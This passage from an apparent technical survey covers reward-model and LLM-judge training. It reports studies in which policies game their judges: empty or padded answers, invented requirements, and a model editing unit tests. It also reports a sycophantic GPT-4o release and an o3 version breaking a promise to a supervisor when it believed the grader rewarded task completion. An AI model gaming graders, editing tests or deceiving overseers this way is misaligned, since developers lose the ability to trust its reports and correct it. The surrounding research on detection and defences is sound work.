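The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each reply with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, almost level with o3. Its outputs added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real. The two Qwen policies scored lower. Still, useless replies can evidently get high Arena-Hard scores, which is another reason for caution about the gains of DeepSeek-R1 and QUBRIC on versions of this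 benchmark.

The table shows how closely several of the trained judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of outputs (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement), and what happened to the policies.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
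| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Access to the gold judge's reasoning separates the two outcomes, while agreement doesn't. Hacking was also more severe when an 8-billion-parameter judge was trained on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens instead of 982. A likely explanation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's detailed reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so an output that fools one fools the other. The other judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so it could detect outputs that exploited them.

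This limits what we can conclude from using a stronger judge as ground truth. The reasoning judges succeeded by the experiment's own standard, which was a high score from GPT-OSS-120B. The failure became visible only when people read the outputs. A falling gold score is good evidence that a policy is exploiting its judge, but a rising one is weak evidence that it isn't, and weaker still if the training judge learned from the gold judge.

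Using several trusted judges from different developers reduces the risk. In Scale AI's rubric experiments, the reference panel credited a criterion only when all three models agreed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that the individual models matched human graders with a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3, within the range of agreement between human graders. It still treats the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. It is unknown whether the Llama policies would have fooled such a panel, since OpenAI developed both of the judges they fooled.

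### Which flaw a policy finds first

Most judges have several flaws, and a policy may exploit only one of them or none. Researchers can feed a judge worthless answers to see which ones it accepts, but a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if its own outputs happen to trigger it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines the two conditions into a measure called exposure, the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow a flawed pattern multiplied by the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose each training step has 256 outputs. If 2% follow one pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the pattern is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. If 0.5% follow another and the judge accepts 90% of those, that pattern is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first pattern has the higher exposure even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

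To test the measure, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on maths problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges compared its answers with the stored ones. The study covered 14 known patterns, such as empty answers, boilerplate openings and bare claims to be correct. The untrained policy almost never produced them (19 times in about 175,000 outputs), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by these patterns. They made three versions, in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern independently of how often the judge accepted it.

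The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in only two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. Within the 300 steps of a main run, the policy never exploited a pattern that earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step at the start.

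In six further runs, the team put only two patterns into the fine-tuning data, at 3% to 3.8% in total, and recorded its predictions before training. It chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors alone would predict different winners. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. In one pair, the judge accepted the winning pattern 61% of the time and the losing one 90%, but the policy produced the winning pattern several times as often.

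All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy prompts, which it had solved in five to seven of eight. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both, so the difference most likely came from how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. The table shows the calculation for a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time.

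| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs accepted | 20% | 64% |
| Advantage if accepted | +2.00 | +0.75 |
| Advantage if rejected | −0.50 | −1.33 |
| Average advantage of the pattern | +1.00 | −0.08 |

On hard prompts, most genuine attempts fail, so a worthless answer with a 60% chance of acceptance does much better than average. On easy prompts, it does slightly worse than a genuine attempt, and training discourages it. The acceptance rates in the table are close to those that Lyu and colleagues measured early in training, when an accepted output received 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Their hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may account for part of the gap. If this explanation is right, developers face a trade-off, because the hard prompts they need to teach a policy anything new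 also encourage it to exploit the judge.

The same arithmetic explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern to take over had replaced the first by step 300.

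Blocking known flaws one at a time is therefore a weak defence. The team repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and another took its place with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

These experiments used one small policy and added patterns the researchers already knew about, at much higher rates than the policy produced them naturally. Three comparison runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy might find flaws the researchers hadn't listed, as the Llama policies did with their invented rules. The results are one more reason to keep testing the judge on the policy's current outputs.

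### Giving the judge an opponent

Another approach is to have a second model point out flaws that the judge might miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The tasks were competition-style maths problems. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

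In the ordinary set-up, the policy writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Debate adds a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. The policy and the critic are the same model with different prompts, and training improves it in both roles. If r is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour the solution, the policy's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

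| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain is small, at two points, and its statistical confidence is overstated because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

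What happened after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without labels can't tell when the peak has passed and so doesn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well the judge's verdicts match the true ones, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). It fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

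Without a critic, the policy learned to insert commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, this commentary appeared in about 90% of its outputs, and by 60% it appeared in nearly all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy still took mathematical shortcuts, but it didn't develop these habits.

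The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked, but they also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

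Telling the critic to be honest did not make the limit unnecessary. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to argue against the solution as strongly as possible. After training, the critics given each prompt behaved the same way, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

Debate was more useful when the judge was weaker. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. The policy exploited a judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged a single solution,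 and requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

A small gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones is less encouraging for judge rewards than it looks, because it doesn't show that the policy has learned mathematics. The gap was large when the policy was trained with the answer key, a sign of overfitting, and much smaller when it was trained with a judge. The policy's behaviour suggests that this is because a way of exploiting the judge can work on every problem, whereas a skill needed for one maths problem may not help with the next. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap widened a lot with the answer key but only a little with the judge. Because exploits can carry over between problems, a few exploitable prompts could also affect behaviour on many others.

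The evidence for debate is still mixed. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy rose with debate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That policy could already solve most of the problems before training, which may explain the difference. Open-ended work has no final answer to settle the argument, so a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

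### A case that reached users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

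This reward came from people rather than a judge model, but it was still a proxy, and training the policy to raise it made the policy worse at what the designers wanted.

The checks before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day.

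The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to win approval will probably score well on them. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when such trials look good.

### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy can exploit a judge just by repeating behaviours that earned reward. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and adjust to it. This is harder to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend.

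Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on either preference. The measure is

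Share of code with double quotes when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

A positive value means that the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might detect that it is being tested. Giving only the grader's preference wouldn't work either, because the model might treat it as the users' preference too.

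The team checked the method on three models that it had trained to please the grader, the user or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly misjudged the model trained to please the user.

The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or the company. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

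The starkest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| Belief from the documents | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

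A model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. The late version's 87% was also close to its rate before it saw any documents. So its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

Labels don't prevent this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward, and the model learned to edit the tests. When choosing between two coding styles, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points in the original model and only 15 in a version with similar training.

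The trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on documents might also change a model in unintended ways. But if the finding holds more widely, it weakens a standard remedy, adding training examples that penalise the bad behaviour. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward on the new examples earns full reward on them too, so training does not push it towards a different aim. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to fail for this kind of policy.

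### What would show that a defence holds

A defence can appear to work because it slows all learning. Under a KL penalty, for example, a policy may look less exploitative at step 500 only because it has changed less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this when testing a defence for rubric rewards. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the policy on prompts unlike those used in training. The paper tracks the gap between the two scores, along with the reward on the training tasks. If that reward grows as fast with the defence as without it but the gap stays smaller, slower learning can't explain the smaller gap. The change in the gap matters more than its size, because a training judge that always scores one point too high adds a point to the gap at every step, even without exploitation.

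This check would have missed the Llama policies that refused to answer, because both of their scores rose together. At least some measurements therefore need a different kind of scorer, such as an answer key, where one exists, or human readers. Reading even a small random sample of outputs would have exposed those policies, and a sudden jump in the score late in training is a good reason to read one.

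Short runs can mislead, as they can when training on majority votes. A trial that stopped at 500 steps would have missed the change in the Llama policies. A reasonable minimum is to train well past the point where an undefended policy fails, then check whether a new exploit has replaced the old one. If a policy can model its grader, the developer would also have to change the policy's beliefs about what the grader rewards and check whether the policy still behaves well.

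Debate meets some of these conditions. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy with an answer key and trained well past the point where the judge-only policy's accuracy began to decline. Slower learning alone is unlikely to explain debate's higher peak, but it could explain part of the stability afterwards, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Training the judge-only policy at the same effective pace, for long enough to earn the same reward, would show how much of that stability comes from the critic.

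## Do a judge's test scores predict the policy it trains?

Tracking a judge's errors during training requires a trusted scorer and a separate training run for each candidate judge. Developers therefore usually choose a judge before training, based on its score on a labelled test. This saves a lot of computation, but it works only if judges with better scores also train better policies.

### How developers test a judge

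For reward models, the standard measure is ranking accuracy. Each test example has a prompt x, an output y⁺ that the label marks as best, and one or more rejected outputs y⁻. The reward model gets the example right if it gives y⁺ the highest score:

Accuracy = (examples in which r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) for every rejected output) / (all examples)

Guessing scores 50% with one rejected output per example and 25% with three.

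This measure counts every error equally, although some matter far more in training than others. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the test pairs the correct answer, Canberra, with each of two wrong answers.

| Answer | Share of the policy's outputs | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sydney | 40% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Vienna | Almost none | 0.9 | 0.2 |

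Each judge ranks one pair correctly, so both score 50%. With judge A, training makes Canberra more common, because the policy almost never writes Vienna and so is almost never rewarded for it. With judge B, the policy learns to answer Sydney.

If a judge sees the stored answer, developers can test it on single outputs by counting how often its verdict matches a human label. VerifyBench does this with reasoning problems from 41 sources. Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer the problems and at least two people label each output. They also built a harder version from 1,000 outputs on which five strong models had split three to two. The best model scored 72.6% on it, barely above the 70.9% a judge would get by rejecting every output.

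To test whether these scores predict training results, the team had three judges filter solutions to maths problems, then fine-tuned a model on the solutions each judge accepted. A judge with 92% accuracy on VerifyBench produced a better model than one with 73%. But another model had written all the solutions in advance, so no policy could learn to exploit the judge.

Neither kind of accuracy depends on how far apart the scores are. A judge that gives a right answer 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Calibration tests do use the size of the scores.

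### Choosing outputs and training policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots, which avoids overlap with the benchmarks used on finished policies. Most prompts have one right output and three wrong ones. A program checked whether outputs followed precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". Two language models had to agree on whether an output was factually accurate. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

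The questions with several right answers come close to testing calibration. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green above brown, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for green and 0.3 for brown would pass. If green scored 0.4 instead, the ranking would still be correct, but training would push the policy to answer red every time.

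Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predicted their performance in best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

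Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. The starting model, already fine-tuned on example answers, averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. The test helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it trained policies of similar quality, with averages close to the 60.3 that Tulu 3 reaches with DPO.

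Some high-scoring reward models trained much worse policies. These reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3, and the mismatch hurt training even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model and the policy on different prompts also hurt, though less. Malik and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks were also weak predictors of training results. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model. Their comparison used the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so it doesn't show which reward models a policy would eventually exploit.

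### Perfect rankings and slow learning

Best-of-n selection depends only on which output gets the highest score, so a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly is always the best choice for it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such a model isn't always the best choice for reinforcement learning, where the size of the differences between scores also matters.

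The relevant quantity is reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's outputs and their mean. If a reward model scores four common outputs 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 in the correct order, its accuracy is perfect but its variance is close to zero. The policy then gets almost no push in any direction. Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

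(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance without adding information, so the researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

They tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of user requests with rated replies. A reward model called ArmoRM supplied the true reward. They trained several proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of outputs from the policy and from other models. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but reduced the gaps between its scores.

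| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

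The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance but at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

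The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because it covers only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Variance affects how fast the policy changes, while accuracy affects whether the changes are improvements. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward the most. Which reward model did best depended on the policy.

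The main experiments used RLOO, which is related to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, that division would cancel a uniform compression of the scores within a group, so the slowdown should be smaller.

### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Variance is a property of the scores as a whole. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, looked at individual errors instead. They analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs to one prompt. It holds a number for each output, called a logit, and outputs with higher logits are more probable. In the simplest case, training changes each logit at the rate

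probability of the output × (its proxy reward − average proxy reward)

A wrong score has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces that output, because the score is weighted by the output's probability. A wrong score below the policy's average is usually harmless too, because training makes that output less likely whether the score is slightly or far too low. The exception is when the judge scores the best output too low.

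The result on rare outputs holds only for a limited training time. For it to hold longer, the output's initial probability must be exponentially smaller. A rare output with a high enough reward could still come to dominate the policy's outputs in a long run. In shorter runs, the result fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that the pattern the policy exploited first was frequently not the one their judges accepted most often.

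Some errors even speed up learning. In one simulation, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start, first with the true rewards and then with a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

| Output | Starting probability | Rate with true rewards | Rate with the mediocre output marked down |
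|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's because the policy writes it ten times as often. Since probabilities add up to one, the best output becomes less likely at first. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre output, its rewards hardly vary and learning nearly stops. This delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the judge marks the mediocre output down, the policy moves straight to the best one.

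By the same reasoning, a judge can also do harm by giving a middling score to a bad output that the policy writes often. The policy can get stuck on that output even though the judge scores the best one higher. How serious this is depends on how the outputs are related. If training on the bad output also makes the best one more likely, as might happen when a partial proof shares its opening with a complete one, the policy need not get stuck.

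### When partial credit hurts

Rubrics and test suites that give partial credit reward mediocre outputs. To find out when this harms training, Shang and colleagues added two constraints to each request, such as starting the reply with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each constraint met with one that gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the untrained policy met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards usually worked.

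Some pairs of constraints were exceptions. Partial credit worked well for them despite unequal starting rates, while the all-or-nothing reward failed because the policy almost never met both constraints. Shang and colleagues also cite a study of policies that almost never produced a fully correct output. In that study, starting with partial credit and later switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. A developer can estimate both starting rates from a sample of outputs before choosing a reward.

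### Counting only the harmful errors

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to define a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected output scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.6. If a reward model gives the better output 0.3 and the worse one 0.4, the error doesn't count, because training would discourage both outputs. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.8, the error counts.

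The researchers compared this measure with ordinary accuracy by training four small policies with 13 reward models each, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to examples whose outputs the policy was likely to write made no consistent difference.

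The results for four of the reward models show why a policy's gain is hard to predict. Accuracy means ordinary ranking accuracy on the training prompts, and the last four columns give each policy's gain in true reward.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo-2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
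| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

Training with InternLM2 produced the best OLMo policy but ruined two other policies. A GPT model preferred the Llama 3.2 1B policy trained with InternLM2 to its untrained version less than 1% of the time. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both outcomes. RM-Gemma had the lowest accuracy of the 13 judges but did well with three of the four policies.

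Accuracy may have looked like a poor predictor partly because of the choice of true reward. Skywork's reward model tops the RewardBench 2 ranking but did poorly in these runs, which used ArmoRM as the true reward. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.2 1B runs with Skywork's model as the true reward. This time, five related Skywork models trained the five best policies, while RM-Gemma dropped from third place to second-last and InternLM2 still ruined the policy it trained.

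The choice of test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did, and its correlations with the gains were negative. The researchers had relabelled the RewardBench 2 examples with ArmoRM, so a different standard of quality can't explain the drop. Conversely, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized RewardBench* that their test predicts results on personalised questions better than earlier tests do, for both best-of-n selection and PPO. The test pairs replies of similar general quality, only one of which suits the particular user.

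### Better verifiers, similar or worse policies

The same problem affects judges that see the stored answer. For example, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to recheck outputs that rules had rejected, which raised its precision on those outputs from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The table shows the trained policies' average score over six maths benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

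| Source of the reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules, with the original model rechecking rejections | 57.3 |
| Rules, with the fine-tuned verifier rechecking rejections | 55.6 |

The run with the more accurate verifier lost most of the benefit, and its policy learned to collect rewards with a single character.

Accuracy also failed to identify the verifiers that were hardest to fool. On the same rejected outputs, xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78. General-verifier, which does write out its reasoning, had the same precision and a higher recall, 0.86. But Huang and colleagues easily fooled every verifier that wrote out its reasoning by using empty or garbled text as answers. The verifiers that gave a direct verdict were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed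 no reward hacking.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compared judges on open-ended medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. Three frontier models scored the trained policies, and each judge's accuracy (F1) was measured against the same three models. On the hard medical questions, two Gemma 4 judges with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76 trained policies that both scored 0.34. Qwen3 8B, used as its own judge, also had an F1 of about 0.76, but its policy ended up worse than the untrained model. On a mixture of hard and easier questions, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the three models more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37, while Grok 4.20's scored 0.46.

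Agreement was still somewhat useful, mainly for ruling out very weak judges. The F1 scores came from only 20 to 40 tasks per dataset, so small differences between judges may be noise. The smaller Gemma judge captured 95% of the available improvement on average, at about 1% of the cost of grading with the frontier models, but the researchers identified it as a good choice only after seeing the results.

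A judge can also train a better policy without being more accurate. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used language models and small programs to check replies against a list of requirements written for each request, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting rankings. The checklist scores matched human preferences about as well as many fine-tuned reward models did. But training on them improved the policy on all three benchmarks reported, by a relative 5.4% to 6.9%, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results. This may be because a checklist identifies specific failures that a general impression of quality misses.

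### Testing on the policy's own outputs

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends tests that resemble the judge's intended use. For reinforcement learning, that means taking prompts from the planned training set and sampling a group of outputs from the policy for each one. The developer would label these outputs and compare the advantages calculated from the labels with those calculated from the judge's scores. Common outputs would then count for more than rare ones, and scores that were too close together would show up as noisy advantages. The share of rubric criteria that a judge marks correctly measures none of this, because it ignores the criteria's weights and the comparisons within a group.

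A test before training still can't include outputs that the policy hasn't yet learned to write. In the experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, agreement on a fixed set of outputs also didn't distinguish the reasoning judges from the others. Such a test therefore can't replace checks during training, and those checks are easiest on tasks with an exact checker.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used such a task. The policy had to give reasons for decisions made under rules written as program code, so an exact verifier could compute whether each reason affected the decision. The researchers first measured how far several deliberately weakened verifiers departed from the truth on generated test cases. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each one while the exact verifier scored every output. One weakened verifier checked only whether the reasons were sufficient, and the policy learned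 to pad its answers with irrelevant reasons. This lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, although the policy's overall F1 score did not reflect the padding.

Applying this design to many judges and several policies would show whether errors measured before training predict the damage done during it. Shang and colleagues covered enough of both, with 13 reward models and four policies, but they used a reward model as the true reward.

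## Does it matter which model wrote the training samples?

An answer key or a judge can score both off-policy and on-policy samples. Off-policy samples save time because some outputs take much longer to generate than others, and waiting for the slowest one leaves hardware idle. Many developers therefore let the policy train while a slightly outdated copy of it writes the next samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that recent results with language models tend to fall slightly outside what the proofs cover, since the proofs assume that the current policy wrote every sample. The age of the samples also matters when choosing between labels and judges, because a scorer's errors may have different effects on old and new outputs.

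### Correcting for older samples

The basic on-policy update, the policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction

average of A × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability the policy gives the token, ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises the log of that probability fastest, and A is the advantage. The average should cover outputs in the proportions in which the current policy would write them. If an older version wrote them, each sample needs a weight, called the importance ratio:

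ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the sample

Suppose the old policy answered "yes" and "no" equally often, and the current one answers "yes" 80% of the time. In 100 stored samples, the 50 "yes" answers each get a weight of 1.6 and count as 80, and the 50 "no" answers each get a weight of 0.4 and count as 20, so the weighted samples match the current policy.

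The exact ratio for an output is the product of all its token ratios, so it can become very large when the output is long. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that when samples are old, a few of them dominate the updates because their ratios are so large. PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this shortcut requires a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole output. They therefore used GRPO only with fresh samples.

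GRPO's clipping rule also comes from PPO. For each token, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2. The table shows a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the old policy generated it. The advantages are for a correct and a wrong output in a group of eight outputs, two of which are correct.

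| Advantage | Probability now | ρ | ρ × A | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | Pushes up |
| +1.73 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 2.08 | None |
| +1.73 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.21 | Pushes up |
| −0.58 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.46 | None |
| −0.58 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.75 | Pushes down |

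In the second row, the token's probability has already risen by more than 20%. Raising it further would leave the value at 2.08, so the token contributes nothing to the update. In the third row, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and the update can still correct it. With fresh samples and one update per batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

PPO scored 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks with clipping at 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. On this scale, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result.

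### Turning scores into preference pairs

DPO needs no importance ratio. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The policy that best meets this goal is

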